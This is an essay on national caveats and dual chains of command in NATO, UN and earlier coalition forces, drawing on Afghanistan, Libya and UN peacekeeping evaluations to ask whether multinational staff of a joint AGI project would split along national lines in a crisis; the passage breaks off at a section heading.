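# National caveats in multinational forces and what they suggest about a joint AGI project in crisis

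## Who commands a multinational force

A multinational force is one that several countries assemble for a single operation, usually through NATO, the United Nations or a looser coalition. Each country lends a contingent of troops, which normally stays together under its own officers, and one force commander directs all the contingents. Each government keeps final authority over its own soldiers, and many also set national caveats, which are restrictions on what their contingents may do. In Afghanistan and in UN peacekeeping, many contingents followed their home government when it disagreed with the force commander. This record is relevant to a newer proposal for several governments to build advanced artificial intelligence together with staff from many countries, since it may help predict whether those staff would act together or divide by nation in a crisis.

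A joint AGI project is a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments sponsor and oversee. This definition follows Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, more cheaply than people can. The project's host state would be the country where its data centres and staff are located. Its most valuable product would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the system.

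A staff drawn from many countries might make the project hard to seize. Suppose a few insiders want to take the weights and use the AI for their own ends. If engineers from one country run the computers, while staff from a second guard the weights and staff from a third control the buildings, the plotters need accomplices from other countries. Any foreigner they approach may distrust them and could warn his own government. In a related argument, Forethought says that each government in a coalition would fear losing power to the others and so would probably insist on checks and balances.

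That protection fails if a crisis causes a national split, in which the staff divide into groups that each follow their own government. A group that already held the data centres and knew how to run them could then take over without foreign accomplices, as long as the foreign staff left or stopped work. Forethought discusses a similar danger, that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. But if each group held something the others could not do without, the work would stop and no group would gain control of the system.

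### What a government keeps and what it lends

Armed forces have long experience of people who serve an international body while belonging to a national one. Governments keep full command of their soldiers, which is complete authority over them, including discipline, promotion and recall. In NATO usage, full command exists only within a country's own armed services, so no NATO commander holds it over another country's troops. Governments lend the force commander operational control, the limited authority to assign tasks to units. The commander can send a borrowed battalion to guard a road, but cannot promote its colonel, put its soldiers on trial or stop its government from bringing it home.

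NATO's capstone doctrine, *AJP-01*, distinguishes command from control. Command is the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control troops. Direction means defining the objectives, the actions needed to reach them, and the resources and procedures. Control is "the authority exercised by a commander over part of the activities of subordinate organizations", or of other organisations not normally under that commander. The phrase "part of the activities" describes fairly well the extent of a force commander's authority over a contingent.

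NATO's first principle of joint and multinational command is unity of command, which means that all forces operate under one designated commander with the authority to direct them towards the agreed objectives. Under the same doctrine, the commander would normally have at least operational control over all NATO or attached forces in the area of operations, but command relationships must take account of national constraints on the use of those forces. Orders may include tasks for particular units "subject to any limitations imposed by nations". If commanders cannot reconcile a difference, they may have to refer it to the strategic level.

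Governments transfer authority over their forces unit by unit and operation by operation. According to the British additions to NATO's text, British officials join the alliance's planning early and make clear how the country intends to participate before NATO confirms its plans for assembling the units, known as force generation. Britain then responds to NATO's instructions on preparing the forces, transferring authority over them and activating the operation. The stated purpose is to keep British participation in line with the government's intent.

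British forces in an alliance operation also have a national chain of command. The Chief of the Defence Staff delegates operational command of British troops to a British joint commander, normally the Chief of Joint Operations at the Permanent Joint Headquarters in Northwood. When Britain leads an operation, the joint commander may pass operational control, or narrower tactical authority, to a British task force commander. In a coalition, he normally appoints a national contingent commander. A British battalion under a foreign general therefore has two superiors in the field, the general who sets its tasks for the coalition and the contingent commander appointed by Northwood.

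### Red cards and the kinds of caveat

A country usually invokes its caveats, or restrictions, through the red card, the right to tell the multinational command that it will not take part in an operation. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, describe the practice in Afghanistan and in earlier NATO operations, where each contingent named one officer to hold the card. That officer decides when to use it based on instructions from home about which kinds of mission the government accepts.

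The two political scientists treat caveats as a form of conditional delegation. A government gives its deployed troops authority over a mission and attaches conditions to it. On this view, a caveat binds the contingent's own officers first. The force commander encounters it indirectly, when an officer otherwise at his disposal declines a task.

Some caveats are official and written, and governments normally notify the multinational organisation and the other contingents of them. Such a caveat may, for example, forbid a contingent to operate in a certain area, or to fire unless someone fires on it first. A force commander who knows of the limit in advance can plan around it, though with less flexibility.

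Governments are often less open about unwritten caveats, and the force commander may learn of one only when events reveal it. Saideman and Auerswald give the example of Kosovo, where violence broke out in the town of Mitrovica after the declaration of independence in early 2008. They write that the violence "may have revealed" restrictions that some members of NATO's Kosovo Force had not previously stated, though the evidence is thin, consisting of conversations with several NATO officers. The case still illustrates why senior commanders called unstated caveats "insidious." Such caveats tend to surface when the commander most needs the troops.

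Officers also spoke of "soft caveats", which deployed units impose on themselves when their officers expect an activity to cause a political backlash at home. A unit might put off a risky operation while politicians are debating the deployment. No minister orders these restrictions, so an investigator would find no such order in the files.

Officers in other contingents have to call home for approval before agreeing to a task, even if no standing rule forbids it. If a neighbouring contingent asks for help at night, the officer may have to wait for an answer from his ministry. Saideman and Auerswald report that these calls happen quite frequently, take time, and can cause controversy in the field and at home. Some governments avoid the delay by leaving the decision to their senior officer on the ground, who usually holds the red card.

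These kinds of caveat overlap, since a duty to call home may be written or unwritten. Outsiders cannot count caveats reliably, partly because many countries classify their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may use force. NATO commanders in Afghanistan knew of between 50 and 80 restrictions, but nobody knows how many informal ones there were.

### The UN policy of 2019

UN peacekeeping starts from a stricter position. Under the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations*, which took effect on 25 October 2019 and replaced a February 2008 policy, member states transfer to the UN the authority to use their contingents for mandated tasks. The Security Council sets the mandate. The Secretary-General holds the authority under the Council and delegates it to the head of each mission, who is usually a civilian.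 The force commander reports to the head of mission.

After the transfer, the UN may issue operational directives only within the Security Council's mandate, within the mission area and for an agreed period. A government may withdraw its contingent before that period ends if it gives adequate notice, so it keeps the power to recall its troops, as it does in NATO.

Paragraphs 43 to 54 cover command inside the mission. The force commander sets up a chain of command from his headquarters through sectors and battalions to smaller units. He needs the head of mission's agreement to launch a major operation or redeploy troops within the mission area. He holds what the UN calls operational command and control, which lets him assign tasks to units, parts of units and individual officers. He does so "in consultation with" the national contingent commander, "as appropriate". The contingent commander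 is a senior member of the contingent who handles personnel, supply and other non-operational matters for his country. The police component has a parallel chain under its own head. The UN generally does not split its formed police units, partly because doing so could weaken command and discipline.

The contributing state keeps administrative control over matters such as pay and benefits, and its national contingent commander exercises that control in the field. Paragraph 52 limits this authority to administration and bars it from adversely affecting the conduct of UN operations.

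Paragraph 53 contains the central prohibition, that soldiers and police under UN command "must not act on national direction or instruction". They must immediately report any instruction from national authorities to their UN chain of command, whatever its content. If the instruction runs contrary to UN orders or policies, the mission reports it at once to UN headquarters in New York, which takes the matter up with the government concerned "as required". Paragraphs 43 to 54 set no penalty for a government that sends such an instruction.

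Governments have an authorised way to object. Paragraph 54 covers what the UN calls a military employment issue, a difference between how the mission uses a unit and how the unit's national doctrine would use it. The dispute may concern the unit's tasks, where its troops are placed or a conflict with the rules of engagement. The national contingent commander raises it with the force commander and then with the head of mission. If neither can resolve it, he may submit it to his own government, which may open discussions with the head of the peace operations department in New York. The force commander can also send the dispute to New York, through the head of mission. Paragraph 54 does not suspend the disputed order in the meantime, and on a plain reading of paragraph 53 the unit should carry it out.

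A UN force commander is responsible for good order among the troops, but the country that sent them keeps the right to investigate them and the responsibility for punishing them. The UN may make a preliminary inquiry into alleged misconduct, investigate it itself if the country does not start an investigation in time, and send soldiers home early. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *United Nations Military Manual* (2024) also includes the contributing countries' criminal law and military justice codes among the laws that apply to peacekeepers.

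Together these provisions leave an officer at greater risk if he obeys the UN than if he obeys his own government. A battalion commander's government may tell him to stay in camp while the force commander orders him out. Under paragraph 53 he should report his government's instruction and leave the camp. If he stays, the mission can complain through UN headquarters and the UN can send him home. If he goes, he defies the government that pays him, decides on his promotion and can put him on trial.

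The reporting duty is also weak because it relies on the people who receive the instructions. An officer who intends to obey his government has little reason to tell the mission about its instruction. The duty does not cover soft caveats, because a unit that holds back without an instruction has nothing to report.

The UN set itself a deadline of October 2021 to review the 2019 policy, but no newer text appears to have replaced it. The military manual of September 2024 cites the policy for the powers of the head of mission and the force commander, and defers to specialised guidance on command. The *DPO Policy on Civil Affairs* (2026), which the head of the UN Department of Peace Operations approved in June 2026, still lists the 2019 policy among its references. Reference lists can lag behind changes, so this is good evidence but not proof.

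### The Beauvais agreement of 1918

The power to refuse is older than NATO or the UN. In March 1918 a German offensive threatened to drive the British and French armies apart, and the Allies chose the French general Ferdinand Foch to coordinate them. At Beauvais on 3 April, the British, French and American governments expanded his role to the strategic direction of military operations on the Western Front. The agreement left tactical control of each army to its own commander-in-chief, who could appeal to his government if he believed an order from Foch endangered his army.

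The governments needed a single direction of the war so urgently that they accepted a foreign general, but they valued the right of appeal enough to write it into the text that gave him his powers. The stated ground for appeal was the safety of the army, so a commander could not properly appeal just because he disliked Foch's plan. A modern red card can be broader, because a government may rule out whole categories of mission in advance. The procedure in paragraph 54 of the UN policy is closer to the Beauvais model, because a national officer who cannot settle a dispute with the international command takes it to his own government.

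NATO's founders made a similar choice. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Saideman and Auerswald point out that each country therefore decides whether and how far to respond with force, even after a direct attack on an ally. For the early operations in Afghanistan, NATO's planners anticipated national caveats where they could and wrote the plan broadly enough for countries to opt in or out of missions and rules of engagement. Governments almost certainly accepted both arrangements deliberately.

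Rules of this kind establish who may refuse and by what route, but not how often refusals happen. An officer may go a whole deployment without using his red card because his government agrees with the force commander or does not want to embarrass an ally. A prohibition may also fail unnoticed. UN rules forbade contingents in peacekeeping missions from answering to their own capitals as well as to the force commander, but UN evaluators later found that this dual line of command existed. To learn how contingents behave when their capital and the force commander disagree, one has to look at what they did.

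## Comparing national restrictions in Afghanistan

Most of what researchers know about national caveats comes from one operation, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan. Diplomats agreed to create it at a conference in Bonn in late 2001, and the UN gave it a mandate to provide security in and around Kabul while a new Afghan government established itself. NATO took command in August 2003 and extended the force across the country by the end of 2006. A separate American-led mission, Operation Enduring Freedom, continued to hunt al-Qaeda in the same territory. Some governments had expected a peacekeeping mission when they joined ISAF, but their troops ended up in a war.

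The contingents in ISAF shared a mission and a NATO chain of command, so differences between them mostly reflect the governments that sent them. Saideman and Auerswald compared the contingents from 2003 to 2009. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, including a former prime minister, two commanders of ISAF and the heads of eight national delegations at US Central Command. They rated the caveats of the 16 countries with at least 500 troops in Afghanistan and studied Canada, France and Germany in detail. For a later book, they conducted more than 250 interviews and studied eight countries closely. *NATO at War*, the book's opening chapter, reports that they also interviewed the officials in national capitals who answered when contingents called home (Auerswald and Saideman 2014).

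### Why governments attach conditions

The two authors start from principal-agent theory, which social scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who is closer to the work, knows more about it and may want something different, so the principal looks for ways to control the agent. In a national chain of command, the government is the principal and its contingent is the agent. A defence minister in Berlin cannot see what a colonel sees in northern Afghanistan, but the colonel's mistakes could end the minister's career, so the minister limits the colonel's authority with caveats.

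A colonel in a multinational force answers to both NATO and his own government, but his government has more control over him because it chooses him for the post, monitors his conduct and rewards or punishes him afterwards. According to *NATO at War*, the alliance has good reason to accept this, because it decides by consensus and relies on voluntary contributions. If it required every member to join every operation, members would vote against most of its missions.

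Besides imposing caveats, governments can control their forces by withholding equipment or permission to use it. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Clinton administration sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but never authorised their use in combat. Governments can also require officers to get approval before acting. In January 2002, American commanders in Bosnia needed Washington's approval to collect six terrorism suspects whom the Bosnian government had to release. The answer took a couple of days, and in the meantime protesters gathered outside the prison.

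Such controls work only if the government can find out what its officers do. Colonel Roger Housen commanded the Belgian contingent in Kabul from October 2003 to March 2004. His duties for ISAF included collecting heavy weapons from Afghan factions, which meant travelling to the dangerous Panjshir Valley. Belgian caveats confined his troops to ISAF headquarters and Kabul airport, and no other country would provide an escort. Housen asked the Belgian defence minister for an exception. The minister refused, but Housen took Belgian troops to the valley anyway. Belgium had no procedure for monitoring him and would have learned of the trips only if someone had died. The story comes from an interview with Housen, but he had little to gain by inventing it. It is a rare case of an officer defying an explicit refusal from home for the sake of the multinational mission.

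### Coalition cabinets and single leaders

All the governments in ISAF had these powers, but some used them much more than others. Saideman and Auerswald attribute the difference mainly to who in each country decides on military deployments. In a coalition government, several parties must agree before troops can go abroad, so the least enthusiastic party can demand conditions, such as keeping the troops out of the most violent provinces. The more committed parties usually give way, because otherwise the country may send nobody or the government may collapse, as the Dutch government did over Afghanistan in 2010. The conditions are hard to remove later because every party would have to agree again.

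A president, or a prime minister whose party holds a majority alone, has less need to bargain and may impose tight caveats or none. The theory predicts restrictions from coalition governments, but its predictions for other governments depend on who is in charge. It divides individual decision makers into two groups. Those who care most about the result of the mission leave their officers free to pursue it, while those who care most about how their soldiers behave restrict them. The theory traces these attitudes to each person's earlier career experiences.

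The table below gives Saideman and Auerswald's ratings. "Loose" means few caveats and "tight" means many. The ratings depend mostly on where the troops could go and whether they could take part in offensive operations. The last column shows average public support for the mission between August 2006 and December 2008, except for the Danish and Italian figures, which come from separate polls.

| Country | Type of government | Caveats | Public support |
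|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Coalition | Tight | No figure |
| Denmark | Coalition | Loose | 48% |
| Germany | Coalition | Tight | 38% |
| Italy | Coalition | Tight | 37% |
| Netherlands | Coalition | Medium | 48% |
| Norway | Coalition | Medium | 49% |
| Sweden | Coalition | Medium | 43% |
| Turkey | Coalition until 2002, then single-party majority | Tight | 18% |
| Australia | Coalition until 2007, then single-party majority | Medium | 47% |
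| Canada | Minority | Medium, then loose | 41% |
| France | President with a prime minister | Medium, then loose | 37% |
| Poland | President with a prime minister | Loose | 21% |
| Romania | President with a prime minister | Tight | No figure |
| Spain | Single-party majority | Tight | 32% |
| United Kingdom | Single-party majority | Loose | 35% |
| United States | President | Loose | 57% |

The authors classify the first eight countries as having coalition governments, and all of these except Denmark had medium or tight caveats. Danish troops fought with few restrictions in one of the most dangerous parts of Afghanistan, and by the end of 2009 Denmark had lost more soldiers relative to its population than any other contributor. The other eight countries varied, as the theory allows. Poland, Britain and the United States had loose caveats, Romania and Spain had tight ones, Australia was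 in between, and Canada and France loosened theirs.

This evidence supports the theory, but less firmly than the count of seven out of eight suggests. Turkey had a coalition government only until 2002, before NATO took over ISAF, and the book discusses it among the countries with single-party governments. Without Turkey, six of seven coalition governments had medium or tight caveats, as did four of the other nine governments by 2009. The contrast is weaker if one uses the earlier ratings, because Canada and France began with medium caveats, which brings the four to six.

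With so few countries, chance could produce a similar pattern. If the ten medium or tight ratings of 2009 had been assigned to the 16 countries at random, the authors' eight coalition countries would have received at least seven of them about 6 per cent of the time. With Turkey moved to the other group, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the theory about 12 per cent of the time.

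The ratings involve judgement. Many of the rules are secret, so the ratings rest on interviews, press reports and a few documents. The article rates Romania's caveats as tight, but the book rates them as medium. The authors also leave out special forces, for which they had little unclassified information, and say that several governments that restricted their regular troops used special forces more freely. A country with tight caveats may therefore have done a good deal of fighting that the table does not record.

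### Canada, Germany and France

In 2002, Canadian officers in Afghanistan needed advance approval for any mission that might harm civilians or their property. In practice, they had to phone home whenever the battle group left its base. In the first half of 2004, Jocelyn Lacroix, the Canadian general leading NATO's effort in Kabul, was under written orders to consult Ottawa before exposing troops to higher risk than usual. Replies could take 24 hours or more, and a few times he had to find another country's troops for a task while Ottawa deliberated.

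Another Canadian general, Rick Hillier, commanded all of ISAF during part of that time. He could give tasks to other countries' contingents, but Ottawa gave him little influence over the Canadian one. Its commander, a Canadian colonel, operated under fairly strict caveats and often refused Hillier's requests. Hillier would have had to call Ottawa to overrule the colonel, who was several ranks below him, and Saideman and Auerswald do not report that he ever called. He frequently used more flexible contingents instead, and he called the Canadian battalion "CAN'T BAT", a pun on its NATO abbreviation, CANBAT.

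Hillier and the colonel belonged to the same army, so they could hardly have distrusted each other as foreigners. The colonel still did not have to obey Hillier, because Hillier was acting for NATO and the colonel answered to Ottawa.

In 2005 Hillier became Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the Canadian armed forces, and loosened the caveats. Officers in the field could now act first and explain afterwards. David Fraser, who led Canadian troops in heavy fighting in the summer of 2006, said he notified Ottawa of his operations but did not need its approval. His successor, Tim Grant, said he could make 99 per cent of operational decisions himself. Grant sent troops out of Kandahar province to help the British in Helmand.

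Saideman and Auerswald attribute the earlier caution to Somalia, where Canadian soldiers on a UN mission beat a detainee to death in 1993. The scandal led to the disbanding of their regiment and the resignation of two successive heads of the armed forces. Hillier's predecessor, Ray Henault, later confirmed that Somalia had influenced his decisions. Hillier, who had served in the Balkans as well as Afghanistan, drew a different lesson because he found the restrictions that followed Somalia enormously frustrating. The explanation fits both men, but someone who knew only their careers could not easily have predicted which lesson each would draw. Saideman and Auerswald could interview the participants afterward, which makes it easier to fit an experience to a decision.

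Canada is also a difficult case for the institutional half of the theory. From 2004 it had minority governments, which might be expected to bargain with other parties as coalitions do. The authors reply that the Canadian opposition parties were too divided to agree on restrictions, so the prime minister could leave the decisions to the military. That is plausible, but it adds a condition to the theory to fit Canada.

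The theory fits Germany better. The Bundestag, the German parliament, had to approve each deployment and renew it every year, and a coalition governed throughout. German troops mostly had to stay in the north of Afghanistan unless the defence minister allowed a temporary exception. Small teams of German mentors lived with Afghan army battalions and helped them plan and fight, but stayed behind when a battalion moved south or east to join an operation. Germany also opted out of part of NATO's rules of engagement by prohibiting lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent, so a German soldier could not fire on fighters who had attacked him and were retreating.

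As violence in the north grew in 2009, the German defence minister removed some of the limits on offensive operations and heavy weapons at a general's request. Members of the Bundestag's defence committee learned of the change only in July. The authors take the secrecy as a sign that ministers feared parliament's reaction. The episode also suggests that a minister in a coalition can loosen caveats without renegotiating the original bargain, at least for a while. The authors think Germany probably tightened its practice again after an airstrike near Kunduz that September killed more than a hundred civilians.

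In France, the president decided the restrictions on troops. Jacques Chirac kept regular French troops in and around Kabul, where there was little fighting, although French special forces saw heavy combat in the south. Nicolas Sarkozy, who succeeded him in 2007 and wanted more influence in NATO, moved troops to a more dangerous area east of the capital. He also let French mentors accompany their Afghan battalions to other regions, though this required a phone call to Paris. French public support for the mission was not rising at the time.

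### Threat, opinion and culture

The article and the book both reject the simpler explanation that countries fight harder when they feel more threatened. Terrorists linked to al-Qaeda killed 53 people in Turkey in 2003 and 191 in Spain in 2004, yet both countries kept tight caveats. Poland and Denmark had loose caveats, though they had suffered no such attack at home. British conduct in Afghanistan did not change after the London bombings of July 2005.

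Past attacks are a crude measure of threat. A harder objection is that losing in Afghanistan would not have led to the conquest of any contributing country, so governments could accept half measures there that they would abandon in a war for survival. Auerswald and Saideman answer with an example from the Second World War. In early 1942 Winston Churchill ordered two Australian divisions that had been fighting in the Middle East to the Dutch East Indies without asking Australia. The Australian prime minister, John Curtin, wanted them home to defend the country against Japan, and he prevailed after heated arguments. The example shows that a government may insist on controlling its troops even when the danger is greatest, but it does not show that coalition governments would still restrict their troops more than other governments would in such a war.

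Public opinion explains the caveats somewhat better than threat does. If politicians restrict troops to keep unpopular wars out of the news, caveats should be tightest where support is lowest. But Polish caveats were loose even though support in Poland was only 21 per cent, and Britain and Germany had very different rules despite nearly the same support. Canada loosened its restrictions as approval fell. Still, no country in the table with support above 41 per cent had tight caveats. Strong public support may therefore prevent the strictest caveats.

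Others attribute caveats to strategic culture, the habits and beliefs about force that a country acquires over decades. Germany's experience of the Second World War clearly shaped its reluctance to fight. But culture changes slowly, and Canada and France changed their rules within a couple of years of getting, respectively, a new military chief and a new president.

NATO Secretary General Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former member of the Dutch parliament, gave another explanation in 2004, saying that parliaments sometimes add caveats when a deployment needs their consent (cited in Mello 2019, *National restrictions in multinational military operations*). Mello distinguishes caveats from parliamentary vetoes and from constitutional limits, such as a rule that troops may go abroad only with a UN mandate. A constitutional limit can block a deployment whatever politicians want, while a parliamentary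 veto matters only if enough members oppose the mission. Denmark, Germany and Sweden all require parliament's approval in advance, but Denmark's caveats in Afghanistan were loose, Germany's tight and Sweden's medium. Explaining the difference therefore requires looking at members' politics as well as their legal power to object.

### Maymana and the Riga promise

In 2006 a riot broke out in Maymana, a city in north-western Afghanistan, and a crowd attacked the base of a Norwegian reconstruction team, a small unit that combined security with development work. The Norwegians were outgunned and called for help. ISAF's command had other contingents nearby, the largest of them German, but could not send them because their national caveats forbade them to leave their assigned areas. British troops, who were then moving into Helmand in the south, eventually sent a relief force. *NATO at War* quotes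 a senior American general as later saying that "it was a near thing".

That judgement comes from a single anonymous interview, but the sequence of events is clear enough. The force commander lacked usable troops when he needed them. Nobody at Maymana had to disobey him, because governments had written the restrictions long before the riot and his headquarters knew it could not order those contingents to move. Such caveats show how far a government is willing to go before a crisis. They are weaker evidence of what its officers would do if an order from the force commander and a new instruction from home arrived together. Saideman and Auerswald studied how much freedom governments gave their officers, but their article did not cover whether the officers stayed within it.

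In November 2005 the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from member countries, called for fewer caveats and an end to undeclared ones. At a summit in Riga in November 2006, NATO's leaders agreed that contingents would help each other in an emergency despite their caveats. The caveats continued to apply outside emergencies, and each government could still judge whether a situation was an emergency.

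The evidence on whether governments kept their promise to help allies is mixed. After a mass escape from Kandahar's prison in the summer of 2008, a French team of mentors and its Afghan battalion arrived to help about 24 hours late because the team needed permission from Paris. Several Canadian officers told Saideman and Auerswald that the delay had seriously affected an important operation. German troops crossed into the western region to support Norwegians based near the boundary. German officials said in 2009 that NATO commanders had never asked their troops to come to the aid of allies, and that the minister could have agreed if they had. Officials from allied countries disagreed. Even if the Germans were right, commanders may have held back because they expected a refusal.

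The promise did little to reduce the overall burden of restrictions. For *Fighting Against Allies*, her doctoral thesis at Massey University, Kingsley (2014) used interviews and leaked American diplomatic cables to trace caveats in ISAF from 2002 to 2012. She found that they constrained about a quarter of the force throughout the decade, even as its total size rose and fell. She also counted more than 200 different caveats. NATO commanders knew of 50 to 80, but their figures date from 2006 and 2008, while Kingsley added up restrictions over ten years.

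Her figure of a quarter is fairly close to Saideman and Auerswald's. In their troop figures for the 16 large contingents in 2009, countries with medium or tight caveats supplied about 20 per cent of the soldiers. The share is that low because the United States, which had loose caveats, supplied more than half of the soldiers. Without the Americans, it rises to about 46 per cent. A force commander with one large and willing contingent can work around restrictions that would cripple a force of equal partners.

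Kingsley concludes that caveats divided the coalition, delayed its progress and helped the insurgents. She has good evidence that caveats obstructed operations, but how ISAF would have done without them is less clear, because fewer countries might have joined. Auerswald and Saideman argue that governments would not put troops under foreign command if they could not influence how the commander used them. If they are right, Germany might not have sent troops to the north without restrictions on their use. An American or British unit would then have had to replace them, or the area would have been left uncovered.

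### Iraq and Libya

Restrictions are common outside NATO too. In the American-led coalition in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, the Japanese contingent could not guard its own perimeter and relied on Dutch troops to do it. *NATO at War* quotes the journalist Thomas Ricks as saying that a Thai battalion's rules did not allow it to leave its camp. Neither Japan nor Thailand belonged to NATO, so the alliance's procedures cannot have caused these limits.

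Auerswald and Saideman also tested their theory on the 2011 air war in Libya, which a loose coalition began in March and NATO soon took over. They report that presidents and single-party governments again had wide freedom to act, while coalition governments had to keep the support of their parliaments. They also found that the type of government was not enough to explain what countries did without knowing where a coalition stood politically and whether other parties could form a government in its place. These refinements make sense, but each one leaves fewer comparable cases for testing the theory.

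Denmark was again an exception among coalition governments. Jakobsen and Møller (2012), in *Good News*, report that every party in the Danish parliament and 78 per cent of the public supported sending F-16 fighters to Libya. Public support was higher than in any other polled country that took part in the first phase. The theory's mechanism can explain this case even if the category of coalition government cannot, because coalitions produce caveats when a reluctant partner demands them, and no Danish party was reluctant in 2011. Denmark was less clearly united over Afghanistan, where about half the Danish public supported the mission, yet Danish caveats were still loose.

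Norway's practice changed between the Kosovo war of 1999 and the Libya operation of 2011, although its form of government did not. Mello notes that Norway ruled out ground attacks by its F-16s in Kosovo. In Libya, under a centre-left coalition, Norwegian F-16s bombed ground targets, but the government still wanted to control how they did so. Norway's official inquiry, Libya-utvalget's *Evaluering av norsk deltakelse i Libya-operasjonene i 2011*, treated national control over the conduct of Norwegian forces as part of its remit. Dutch F-16s helped enforce the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets.

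The political scientist Per Marius Frost-Nielsen compared the Danish, Dutch and Norwegian contributions in a 2017 article. As Mello summarises, he tested three explanations: bargaining between parties at home, concern for the alliance, and leaders' risk aversion. Each accounted for at least one country. Frost-Nielsen concluded that domestic politics helps explain whether a government imposes caveats, while outside pressure explains which kind it chooses. This is a useful correction to Saideman and Auerswald, who explain caveats almost entirely through domestic politics. A government that has to satisfy both a doubtful coalition partner and an impatient ally may look for a restriction that causes the ally little difficulty.

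### Forces for Ukraine and Gaza

Governments have continued to set such terms for forces formed or planned since 2025. On 6 January 2026, Britain and France signed a declaration with Ukraine in Paris on sending troops there after a ceasefire. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said German forces could contribute from neighbouring NATO territory, and that his government and the Bundestag would decide the form and extent of any contribution. Italy and Poland ruled out sending soldiers to Ukraine. The limit Merz described is geographic, like Germany's main caveat in Afghanistan, and he too led a coalition government.

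In November 2025 the UN Security Council authorised an International Stabilization Force to help demilitarise Gaza, among other tasks. Indonesia offered one of the largest contingents. In February 2026 its foreign ministry said that Indonesian soldiers would do humanitarian work and take no part in combat or in disarming armed groups. It also reserved the right to end the deployment if the force departed from those terms. Indonesia has a president, so under the theory his priorities would explain these limits. Because of them, the force commander would have to find other troops for the most dangerous part of the mandate.

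## UN evaluations of contingents that took orders from home

Restrictions set in advance, like most of those in Afghanistan, show little about what an officer does when an order from the force commander conflicts with an instruction from home. More direct evidence comes from the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which audits and evaluates the UN's work and can report directly to the General Assembly. Its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014) examined how peacekeepers responded to attacks on civilians and found that some contingents had followed instructions from their capitals over the orders of UN commanders. The International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020) quotes a UN University report as saying that no earlier UN document had described the role of contributing countries in such "black-and-white terms".

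### The 507 incidents

Nine UN missions, with about 97 per cent of the UN's uniformed peacekeepers, had a mandate to protect civilians at the time. OIOS covered eight of them, in Lebanon, Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire, Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Darfur, Abyei and South Sudan, and focused most on Congo and South Sudan. It left out Mali, where the mission had begun only in April 2013. OIOS reviewed UN documents and outside research, sent each mission a questionnaire and held 170 interviews. The interviewees included UN officials in New York and in the field, host governments, contributing countries, civil society groups and all five permanent members of the Security Council.

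OIOS evaluators studied how missions reacted to violence using the Secretary-General's regular reports to the Security Council, which described 507 incidents involving civilians from 2010 to 2013. They counted any political or military intervention during an attack as an immediate response. Missions reported an immediate response in 101 of the incidents, or 20 per cent. The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei and 26 per cent in Congo, but below 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan. The evaluators had hoped to check effectiveness against independent conflict databases, but the definitions did not match, so the figures depend on what missions reported to UN headquarters. The figures probably miss few interventions, since missions have good reason to report them.

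OIOS also listed the ten deadliest attacks described in those reports. No mission reported responding while any of these attacks was under way, though all reported taking some action afterwards.

| Date | Place | Civilians killed | Mission's response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2011 | South Sudan | 600 | Air patrols, more troops in the area, reconciliation work |
| 8–22 August 2013 | Eastern Darfur | 500–600 | Support for local mediators, evacuations, help with aid |
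| July 2013 | Pibor County, South Sudan | Over 328 | Investigation, patrols, political talks |
| March 2010 | Western and Southern Darfur | Over 182 | Talks with local leaders and officials |
| 22–30 July 2013 | Central Darfur | 150 | Help with aid for displaced people |
| August–September 2012 | Katoyi, Congo | Over 112 | Human rights investigations |
| 14–15 December 2010 | Mabanga ya Talo, Congo | Over 100 | Investigation, temporary bases, more patrols |
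| 3–6 April 2013 | Central and Southern Darfur | Over 100 | Medical supplies, protection for people relocating |
| 8 February 2013 | Wangar, South Sudan | Over 100 | Investigation, talks to prevent retaliation |
| 4 January 2013 | Gold mine, Darfur | 100 | Evacuation of the wounded, aid flights, more patrols |

The date of the Mabanga ya Talo massacre is probably wrong. OIOS cites a UN report from early 2010 for it, so the attack must have happened earlier, most likely in December 2009.

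The list does not record whether a force commander ordered any contingent to intervene in these attacks. In most of the 507 incidents, UN personnel were not at the scene and did not reach it before the attack ended, but this does not show that they disobeyed orders. Some may have been a day's drive away with no orders to move.

The cases in which troops were present are more informative. UN soldiers were on site when rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012 and when attackers destroyed the South Sudanese town of Likuangole in December 2011, but did not use force to protect civilians in either place. Only four missions told OIOS that they had ever fired a warning shot, and three that they had ever fired to kill. One exception came after the destruction of Likuangole, when about 8,000 armed youths advanced on the neighbouring town of Pibor and the UN mission helped the South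 Sudanese army turn them back by moving armoured vehicles into their path.

### What commanders said about their capitals

In paragraphs 35 to 38, OIOS describes the dual line of command in UN missions. Interviewees from governments, the UN Secretariat and the civilian and military sides of missions consistently said that some contributing countries imposed written and unwritten national caveats. These caveats effectively ruled out the use of force. Interviewees generally thought the governments did not want to endanger their troops.

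Interviewees also said that when commanders in the field received an order, they routinely reported it to their capitals and asked for advice. They then followed that advice, even if it conflicted with the orders of the force commander or a brigade commander. Several commanders confirmed this to the evaluators, including some from a country that other interviewees had mentioned.

Officers in Afghanistan also phoned home, but NATO accepted the practice and the UN did not. The commanders of UN contingents were therefore admitting that they broke UN rules, and they had little reason to invent that. Officials who run missions might exaggerate the influence of capitals to shift blame for their own failures, but that would not explain the commanders' statements.

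The evidence still lacks detail. OIOS did not name the countries, say how many commanders "several" meant, or describe a particular order and the instruction that overrode it. It said interviewees had given examples of peacekeepers who failed to follow orders or stayed put near deadly violence, but it did not include those examples. It also did not estimate how many orders contingents carried out without difficulty. Governments will often agree with the force commander, so contingents may regularly consult them without refusing many orders.

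### Why the official record shows so few refusals

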